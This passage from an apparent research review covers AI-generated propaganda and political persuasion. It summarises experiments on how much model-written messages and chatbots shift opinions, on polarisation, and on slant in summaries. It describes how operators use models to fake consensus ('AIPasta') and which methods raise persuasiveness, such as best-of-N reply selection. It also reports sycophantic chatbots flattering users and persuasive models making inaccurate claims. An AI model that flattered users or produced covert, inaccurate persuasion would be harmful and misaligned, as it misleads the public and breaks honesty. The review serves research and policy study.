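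The creators feared that deception could lead to arrest or a defamation case, and an influencer caught cheating could lose the reputation that brought in work. Indian fact-checkers noticed that people used the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs less after it introduced a $1 monthly fee. Few propagandists would find $1 too expensive, but paying it linked them to an identifiable account.

In Taiwan, the defenders worried more about what Daepp and colleagues call distortion, which means trying to make some stories seem widespread and crowd out others. Tang, whom they interviewed, compared it to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic. After a government alert mistranslated a satellite launch as a missile launch, accounts posted many versions of the same messages about it. Researchers call this technique "AIPasta", because AI rewords what operators used to copy and paste.

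Language models were most useful for this sort of work. One Indian influencer explained that varied captions help push a hashtag up the rankings without looking like a paid campaign. Foreign accounts used to give themselves away by clumsily converting the simplified characters used in mainland China to Taiwan's traditional ones, but models can now avoid those mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of accounts that were arguing with one another on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English in the United States.

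Daepp and colleagues use these findings to dispute an earlier explanation for the shortage of political deepfakes. Simon and others had stressed technical limits and the fact that misinformation already met demand. Daepp and colleagues think law, reputation and social context held creators back. If so, the restraint applies mainly to people with a reputation to lose and does little to stop an anonymous troll group, especially one working from abroad.

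The study's evidence about motives is limited. Indian creators had good reason to tell researchers that they didn't deceive people, and the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so it learned about motives there from the operators' opponents. Many of its examples are also images, audio and video rather than text. But the interviews suggest that a search for lies would miss much of what propagandists use AI for, including most partisan perspectives.

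### How the two sides answer each other

Worried researchers can reply to the sceptics' point about attention that some people have to read what they are sent. In an experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others there was no detectable difference. Officials who read public comments are in a similar position. An operation aimed at them has to appear to come from many citizens, but it doesn't need a mass audience.

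Operators can also buy an audience. Daepp and colleagues describe a grey market in which Indian campaigns hire influencers, pay content farms that have built up followings, and send messages directly through encrypted apps. This is evidence that attention is what costs money, but it weakens the claim that the difficulty of getting attention will stop operators.

Simon and Altay, themselves sceptics, allow an exception to the argument about demand. Machine-written text could have more influence where little other information is available. That could be the case in a language with few speakers, in a town without a newspaper, or in the first hour after an event, when a model's interpretation can appear before reporters have established what happened. Simon and Altay doubt that such text would outperform authentic reporting even there, but it would face less competition.

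Sceptics have a strong reply to warnings about swarms of fake accounts. If people give little weight to strangers, 500 strangers may not sway them much, and platforms often catch large networks of fake accounts. But nobody can count the networks that platforms miss. A fake consensus also doesn't depend on readers trusting any one account, because its effect comes from the number of accounts and their apparent independence.

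The two sides also read the 2024 elections differently. Simon and Altay think the absence of the predicted AI disaster supports what decades of research on persuasion had led them to expect. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against taking that outcome as a sign of stability. They have a point, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026, and few could run a set of accounts for weeks without help. But people could say that the harm has not happened yet after any number of uneventful elections. Worried researchers would make their case easier to test if they said what reach or effect they expected, and by when.

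### Where they part

Both sides accept that text is cheap to produce, so the dispute is about four other questions. One is whether machine-written political text changes minds. If a single article shifts its readers' opinions by several points and the change lasts, a propagandist's only remaining obstacle is reaching people. If the change is tiny or gone within a week, a propagandist would gain little even if the text were free.

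They also differ on whether such text divides people. Sceptics worry less because people mostly read what they already agree with, so the text reaches few opponents it could convert. But an article that converts nobody could still push its readers further from the other side or make them dislike that side more.

Another question is whether real operations gain anything from language models. An operator could save a great deal on writing and still have no readers. To show a gain, investigators would need to find that operations using models reach more people, last longer before discovery, or influence their targets more than earlier operations did.

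Finally, the two sides disagree about how well safeguards will work. Simon and Altay expect company policies, regulation and public scrutiny to make misuse at least somewhat harder. Olejnik thinks that controls on access to models have already lost much of their value, because an operator can download a capable model and run it privately. He prefers to look for the accounts that spread the text.

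## How far machine-written political arguments change minds

Most experiments on AI and political persuasion now use chatbots, which can answer a reader's objections. A written partisan perspective can't respond to its readers, so the closest tests are those that use static messages. One of the first large tests of this kind used real propaganda.

### One text, read once

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six short articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021, they showed the original and generated articles to 8,221 American adults and asked them whether they agreed with the main point,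 such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border.

Among people who read no article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read one of GPT-3's articles and 47.4% of those who read an original article. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point. When the researchers excluded them, the remaining gap between GPT-3's articles and the originals could have been due to chance. Only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy, so at least some people agreed with the claim without trusting the article.

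More readers agreed with GPT-3's articles (52.7%) than with the originals when the researchers improved its instructions and counted only the best of its three articles on each subject. But they chose the best articles by how many readers agreed with them, so some may have ranked highest by chance. A propagandist would have to choose before anyone had read the articles.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on ordinary policy arguments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated the policy again. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points, compared with a text on an unrelated subject. The average gain across four other policies, including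 a carbon tax, was about 3 points.

Messages by ordinary people did about as well, at 3.4 points on smoking and 2.4 on guns. In the gun experiment, about 94% of those who read the model's messages assumed a human had written them. Readers also thought the model's messages came from better informed, more logical and less angry authors than the human messages did.

### Why 19 points and 3 points don't compare

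Goldstein and colleagues measured the effect of GPT-3's propaganda by the share of people who agreed, a yes/no outcome, while Bai and colleagues measured the effect of its policy arguments by people's average position on a 100-point scale. The two effects are therefore not directly comparable, even though the first number is about six times the second.

Suppose that 100 people choose between strongly disagree (0), disagree (25), neutral (50), agree (75) and strongly agree (100). An article moves 20 of them from neutral to "agree". The share who agree rises by 20 percentage points, while the average position rises by

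20 × 25 / 100 = 5 points

If the article had instead moved those 20 people from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", the average would again have risen by 5 points, but the share who agree would not have changed. A yes/no measure counts only people who switch sides, so it depends on how many were close to switching beforehand. A given change in the average therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the share who agree.

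The topics also differed. Probably few Americans had a firm opinion about Saudi money and the border wall, whereas most had heard years of argument about guns. People in the propaganda experiment were also asked to accept a factual claim they had just read, which is easier than changing their minds about a policy.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), though mainly about chatbots, gives good estimates of how much single messages by newer models persuade. A 200-word message on a political issue moved the opinions of readers in Britain by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o wrote it, and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. These effects are about twice as large as those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but the countries and issues also differed, so the gap doesn't measure model progress alone. Some of the same researchers had earlier found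 that making models larger brings diminishing gains in the persuasiveness of single messages.

### What conversation adds

In the main part of the study, 76,977 people across three experiments each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 British political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

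Conversations were more persuasive than static messages, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. A static message still had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, even though people can read 200 words in about a minute.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues think their much larger sample settles the question in favour of conversation. Their conversations were more persuasive than their messages, but people in a conversation also read more, and the study had no long static text for comparison. A 900-word partisan article can contain several times as many claims as a 200-word message, so it might move opinions by more than 7 points if people read to the end.

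### What makes a model more persuasive

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the biggest difference.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Having a second model choose the most promising reply (smaller gains with leading commercial models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
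| Using ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size but differed in their post-training, the later stage when a developer shapes a model's behavior. OpenAI had not presented the newer version as a persuasion tool, so an ordinary product update can make a model considerably more persuasive.

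Anyone with enough conversations to train on could copy the method in the second row. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method improved a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Narrative-LLAMA, the small model trained on the pipeline's viewpoints, also has 8 billion parameters.

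Personalisation increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The models received participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party, but no form of personalisation added more than one point. Different people seem to respond to much the same arguments. A propagandist using current models would therefore lose little persuasive effect by sending everyone the same article.

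Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The researchers used a model to fact-check the claims and compared its work with that of professionals. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and many of the extra ones were wrong.

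The false claims don't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly further but it became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of producing so many claims, but readers still come away with them.

A chatbot that combined the most effective choices would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

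### Candidates and campaign adverts

Voters may be harder to persuade about a candidate they already know than about a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics.

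More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This figure measures how far their preferences shifted, not the percentage who switched candidates. Someone whose preference for Trump falls from 90 to 86 will still vote for him. According to Lin and colleagues, the effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video adverts.

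Policy arguments worked better than arguments about a candidate's character. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to the Nature Asia press release, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, whereas most readers of covert propaganda don't know that someone is trying to persuade them.

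Lin and colleagues took their figures for adverts from earlier research, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a chatbot and a campaign video in the same experiment. They ran two experiments, with seven models and 19,145 Americans in total. In August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the case, and a third group watched a video unrelated to politics.

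The chatbots raised the share of supporters by about 20 percentage points (an effect of 0.203) and the video by about 14 (0.135). The researchers calculated these effects by converting answers on a five-step scale into a yes/no outcome. Neither figure is comparable to Lin's 3.9 points or Hackenburg's 6.1.

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the short adverts, but they also had more time. A typical conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, while a speaker says perhaps 150 words in a minute. The result shows that a campaign can persuade a willing listener more with a chatbot than with a short advert, but not that the chatbot's arguments were better.

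The minimum wage comparison is weaker. A technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used a result from one of their earlier studies. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the video's effect was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

### Which model persuades best

In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 followed at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The August 2025 models ranked similarly, with Claude first and Grok usually last.

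On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude's lead over Grok is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-5 could be. The ranking also averages results from two sets of instructions. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude (20.4 against 17.4) when the researchers told the models only to persuade, but Claude scored higher (20.3 against 11.0) when they told the models to use information. An operator who picks the "most persuasive model" from the overall ranking could easily do worse than one who tries a few prompts.

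All four models had larger effects when they argued for the policy than when they argued against it. Claude's effect was 26.2 percentage points when it argued for the policy and 11.8 when it argued against. Supporting the policy was the Democratic position on both issues, so the difference may come from arguing in favor of a policy rather than from arguing for the left.

However, the researchers always had the chatbot argue against a participant's existing opinion. Opponents of the policy heard the case for it and supporters heard the case against it, so the two results come from different people. Chen and colleagues suggest that conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be unusually open to persuasion, or that these two policies may be easier to defend than to attack, but they don't choose between these explanations.

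*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned the political direction of a chatbot's arguments. In it, 1,523 Americans discussed gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with various models for three minutes. Chatbots told to argue the conservative side multiplied the odds that a participant ended up on that side by about 2.2, while those told to argue the liberal side multiplied the odds of a liberal answer by about 1.5. If anything, the conservative chatbots were more persuasive, though the two sides used different models and the difference could be partly due to chance. The results don't support the idea that models persuade people only leftwards.

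### Against the best human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher comparison than a short video. It compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with people who had a record of persuading others. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and their conversation partners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

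| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing them. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

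The models' advantage came largely from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

People writing partisan articles have as much time and space as they like, so writing slowly doesn't handicap them as it did the debaters. In the older experiments with static messages, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were about as persuasive as human writers. The large lead over world champion debaters may therefore be specific to live chat.

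### Do facts help?

The studies' results conflict on whether telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, that instruction was the most effective of eight and beat plain instructions by 2.3 points. Appeals to values and questions about personal experience did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that groups of persuaders who made more checkable claims had larger effects, whether human or machine. Slowing the models down cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their advantage disappeared.

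Chen and colleagues gave their models the same fact-heavy instructions and found no overall benefit. Claude and Grok improved slightly, though the gains could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 dropped by about 4 percentage points in the first experiment and GPT-5 by about 9 in the second, and a drop in both experiments is hard to dismiss.

The researchers then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten tactics. With plain instructions, GPT-5 often urged people to act, such as by calling their state representative, and conversations with more of these appeals had larger effects. Citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. The fact-heavy instructions may have led GPT-5 to use its best tactic less. But a chatbot may also suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced, so the tactic could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

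The other side's evidence has a similar weakness. Slowing the models down reduced the length and speed of their replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of facts. The choice of issues may also explain some of the conflict. Chen and colleagues used two familiar American disputes, while many of the 707 British issues must have been new to participants. The models' lead over human persuaders was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, which fits the idea that facts help most when people don't already know them.

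Facts also seem better at changing opinions than at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models encouraged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Instructing the models to rely heavily on facts was among the best ways to change opinions about the petition, but it ranked last of eight at getting people to sign. Across models and instructions, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing.

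This limits what a campaign can learn from all the other experiments. A message may shift opinions on a 100-point scale but do little for turnout or donations, or it may get supporters to act without changing their opinions. In the petition experiments, the models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and behaviour mostly among those who already had.

### What is left after a month, and after ten

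Most of the change fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

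About 14% of the models' effect remained after ten months, so the loss seems to slow down over time. If opinions drifted back at a constant rate, an effect that had shrunk to 40% after one month would be down to 16% after two and almost gone after ten. This comparison mixes different studies and models, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts. Timing matters for a campaign because an argument heard two days before an election has lost much less of its effect by polling day than one heard the previous winter.

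The effect on behaviour may fade just as quickly. In the same study, models raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and could no longer detect either effect.

All these follow-ups concern conversations. An article's effect may fade faster because readers spend less time on it, or more slowly if they see the same point again elsewhere.

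### Surveys are not elections

The petitions and donations were real, but the people who signed and gave had agreed to take part in a study. None of these experiments tested persuasion on people going about their ordinary lives, as a field experiment would. This matters because political messages often have larger effects in the laboratory than in the field, as Simon and Altay point out.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also mention reports that campaigns now use AI to exchange text messages with voters, so a field experiment should be possible. Reading a static article takes less effort than holding a conversation, so the difference between its effects in a survey and in real life may be smaller.

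The experiments also lag behind the technology. They tested models as recent as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, but not OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder. Better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed, so the effects of these newer models could be larger or much the same. The most recent estimates for single messages are for even older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

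### From an argument to an account of the news

A partisan perspective on Biden's emissions pledge describes an event and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion, whereas nearly all the texts in these experiments argued openly for a policy. The propaganda articles come closest in form, and they had a large effect on whether people accepted a factual claim. A partisan perspective could do the same for claims such as the $1,200 household bill. The 2-to-7-point range for single messages is a better guide to whether readers would then change their minds about climate policy.

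Instructing a model to take a side seems to matter more than the model's own political lean. Aldahoul and colleagues chose some models because they leaned left or right on a subject, but told them only to stay on topic, and these conversations had no detectable effect. Telling the models to argue for a side raised the effect by 10.6 percentage points. A request for a partisan perspective is an instruction of this kind, so the lack of an effect from ordinary conversation does not show that slanted articles will fail to persuade.

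Labelling a perspective as left or right may make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party. A propagandist, however, would leave the label off. Labels that only identify text as machine-written may not help much, since they did not reduce the effect of messages in earlier research.

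A rough calculation shows how much the sceptics' point about attention matters. Suppose an article moves its readers by 6 points and 40% of that remains after a month. If one voter in a hundred reads it, average opinion will have moved by

6 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.024 points

Ten articles would not necessarily have ten times the effect of one on the same readers, because later articles may repeat what the first one said. None of these experiments measured the effect of reading slanted news every day for months, as committed partisans do.

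Bai and colleagues found that the models' messages worked better on people who already supported the policy. Someone who started at 80 on the support scale moved about 2.5 points more than someone who started at 30. If partisan articles work the same way, they would win over few opponents while making their own side more certain.

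## Whether partisan perspectives drive people further apart

An article that changes minds can bring two political camps closer together or push them further apart, depending on who reads it. Suppose Democrats' average support for Biden's emissions pledge is 80 out of 100, Republicans' is 30, and the two camps are the same size. An article in favour of the pledge raises each reader's support by 6 points, about as much as a single machine-written message did in the British experiments.

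| Who reads what | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average of both camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads anything | 80 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| Half of Republicans and a tenth of Democrats read the article | 80.6 | 33 | 47.6 | 56.8 |
| Half of Democrats and a tenth of Republicans read the article | 83 | 30.6 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| Each camp mostly reads its own side: the article reaches half of Democrats and a tenth of Republicans, and an equally effective article against the pledge does the reverse | 82.4 | 27.6 | 54.8 | 55 |

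The article raises average support by the same amount whichever camp most of its readers belong to, but the gap between the two camps narrows if most are Republicans and widens if most are Democrats. When each camp mostly reads its own side's article, the two articles' effects cancel out in the overall average, so a pollster who tracked only that average would miss that the gap had grown by almost 5 points.

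More generally, if a share *d* of Democrats read the article and move *a* points, and a share *r* of Republicans read it and move *b* points, the gap changes by

*d* × *a* − *r* × *b*

The gap can therefore widen even if both camps read the same article equally often, as long as it works better on people who already agree. Bai and colleagues found that a typical supporter moved about 2.5 points more than a typical opponent, a difference that would widen the gap by 1.25 points if half of each camp read the article. Warnings about bias could have a similar effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. A "left-leaning" label might likewise put off Republicans whom the article could have persuaded, while Democrats read it as before.

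These calculations do not cover affective polarisation. An article can raise or lower a reader's opinion of the people on the other side without changing the reader's view of the pledge.

Few experiments have measured either kind of polarisation after people read machine-written accounts of the news. Most of the evidence comes from short conversations with chatbots about policy, so it applies to partisan perspectives only by analogy.

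### Meeting the other side through a machine

Many people try to avoid their political opponents, but some who would refuse to listen to a person may listen to a chatbot. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) offered 608 Americans a choice between talking about immigration for three minutes with a partner from the other party and thinking about their own death for some time. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the partner was human, but only 5.06 minutes if it was a chatbot.

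In the next experiment, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy. The researchers told the model to answer as a typical member of the other party, without giving it any positions to defend. The average Republican moderately supported environmentally friendly products, but before the conversation Democrats thought the average Republican opposed them. After the conversation, participants' estimates of the other side's views were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their feelings towards the other party were 4.3 points warmer on a 100-point scale.

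Everyone in that experiment talked to the political chatbot, so Lira Luttges and colleagues ran another with comparison groups. The 679 participants were all Democrats. Those who talked to a "Republican" chatbot gave Republicans an average warmth rating of 29.2 out of 100, compared with 17.0 among those who debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who played Space Invaders.

The "Republican" chatbot exaggerated Republicans' environmental views but still made Democrats' estimates of those views more accurate. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 on the environmental scale and the chatbot scored 3.08, but Democrats had guessed even lower. Republicans already had a fairly accurate idea of Democrats' views and learned less.

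This benefit depends on the text being more accurate than what the reader already believes. On the election-survey questions that Jeoung and colleagues used, all six models exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did. Someone who relied on one of those models could have ended up with a less accurate view of the other side than they had before.

The conversations also had a small effect on behaviour. After talking to a political chatbot about immigration, 67% of people chose to have a real conversation with someone from the other party rather than think about death for three minutes, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

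In a final experiment with 1,104 Democrats, the chatbot raised warmth by 0.46 standard deviations straight after the conversation, but a week later the effect was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Combining this follow-up with the earlier experiment's gave an effect of 0.12, mostly among the strongest partisans.

In the environmental experiments, the researchers also asked participants to find out how the other side thinks. People who come across a conservative column in a social media feed have not been asked to do this, and may read it looking for something to be angry about.

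### Agreement from an unexpected direction

People can usually guess someone's position on a political issue from their party, so an ordinary conversation can't show whether they react to the party or the position. Researchers can give a chatbot any combination of the two. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans choose a political issue and write down their view. Each participant then exchanged up to four messages with a version of GPT-4.1 that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with their view.

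The researchers measured affective polarisation as the difference between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. It averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Compared with people who talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them, it was 5.3 points lower among those who talked to an opponent who agreed and 3.1 points lower among those who talked to a member of their own party who disagreed. People who talked to an agreeing opponent mainly warmed to the other party, whereas people who talked to a disagreeing member of their own party cooled towards their own. Both changes count as less polarisation, though few people who hope to heal political divisions want to do it by making people like their own party less.

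Participants also came to think the two parties were closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points after talking to an opponent who agreed with them. Their own positions hardly changed, so affective polarisation can evidently fall without persuasion.

Kim and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the difference could come from agreeable allies making people more partisan rather than from the other chatbots making them less so. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers followed up at least four weeks later. People also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, which is a drawback for anyone building a product around them.

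For a Democrat, reading a right-leaning perspective on the pledge is like talking to an opponent who disagrees. A chatbot in that role lowered affective polarisation by 3 points in the initial analysis, but the effect disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. These results suggest that the most useful parts of a partisan perspective are the ones its readers don't expect, such as right-leaning outlets mentioning the mineworkers' support for Biden's climate agenda. The pipeline's contrastive prompt discourages such points.

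### Softening a headline

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) ran two of the few experiments on real news items. They took ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, choosing those that conservatives trusted least, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them.

In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The changes had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or complete the 176 conservative participants found the headlines, or on how willing they were to consider the writer's view. Most of AutoJourn's published edits are similar word swaps, so its large gains on an automatic bias detector may make little difference to readers.

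In the second experiment, the model could rewrite whole sentences in a style that suited conservatives. The same headline now described a "recent stance" that was "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives rated the new versions 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale. The 172 liberals also trusted the new versions slightly more.

The rewriting that brought this improvement may also have changed the meaning. The original writer asserted that the order permits discrimination, while the new headline attributes that view to unnamed people. Separate raters thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of the rewritten headlines, compared with 24% for the word swaps. A publisher rewriting headlines this way could win conservatives' trust by no longer telling them what the columnist thinks.

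Feroz and Kunst also had six models answer as simulated readers. All six predicted that conservatives would respond to the word swaps, and three predicted that the sentence-level rewriting would put liberals off. Neither happened with real readers, so a newsroom that tested its rewrites on simulated readers could have been misled both times. The study measured trust and openness, so it can't show whether conservatives felt warmer towards liberals afterwards.

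### Chatbots that agree with their users

A model can also produce one-sided political text by telling users that they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested its effects in three experiments with 3,285 people, covering gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Chatbots made especially agreeable increased the extremity of people's attitudes and their overconfidence. According to Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the standard models in those experiments did not affect political attitudes.

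Conlon and Schwardmann then ran their own experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, including how to invest, how much to give away and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others did not. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the distance between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

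The chatbot flattered people by giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but the conversations still brought the two groups' choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery, and people who used it made more accurate choices in tasks with a right answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the choices converged less but ended up no further apart than without a chatbot.

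Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% wrongly thought the chatbot would drive choices apart. But most of the 30 tasks have nothing to do with political parties, and few people have long argued about questions such as how to split a sum of money with a stranger. The result is therefore weaker evidence about abortion or immigration, where Rathje's team found no effect of ordinary models in either direction.

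### Slant in summaries

Readers can also receive a slanted account without asking for one. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* covered 20,344 American news articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models wrote a default summary of each article, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the default summaries from each partisan set and calculated

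*P* = (how well it separates default from Democratic summaries) − (how well it separates default from Republican summaries)

If the classifier told default summaries from Democratic ones 80% of the time and from Republican ones 84% of the time, *P* would be −4, meaning the defaults were closer to the Democratic version. The average *P* was negative on every topic, from −2.1 on LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6 on guns, which also had the most extreme single result, −9.5.

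The measure compares a model's default summary with the summaries the same model writes from each party's perspective. If a model caricatures Republicans more than Democrats, as several did in Nudo and colleagues' experiment, even a neutral summary would look closer to the Democratic one. The models are also old, and three of the four had only 7 billion parameters.

Current products seem less likely to drive people apart. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. The summaries were less politically biased and less negative in tone than the articles. Calmer summaries might leave readers less hostile, but the audit did not test readers.

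Summaries can change an article's tone without favouring a party. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models tested changed the framing, for instance from neutral to negative, in about 15% of their summaries of news interviews and product reviews. One small model did so in 34.5%. Slant can also depend on the language of the prompt. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that models wrote more favourably about China's positions when prompted in Chinese than when prompted in English.

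### Answers that follow the question

People on opposite sides of an issue often use different words for the same thing. *Framing the Narrative* tested how much those words affect a model's answer, using ten models and ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. One version of a question might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants", with the rest unchanged. The researchers scored each answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other.

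On average, the wording moved the answers 0.74 points towards the side that uses it. Questions with a built-in political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services, moved them 1.14 points. Some of that second shift is just the model responding to what the user said, since someone who asks about strained services will get an answer about them.

Wording alone sometimes put a model on the opposite side of the issue:

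| Share of question pairs where the answer changed sides | Multiple choice | Free text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The closed models rarely changed sides in their free-text answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Most of their multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, compared with less than 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The free-text figure for open-weight models is uncertain, since it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the answers.

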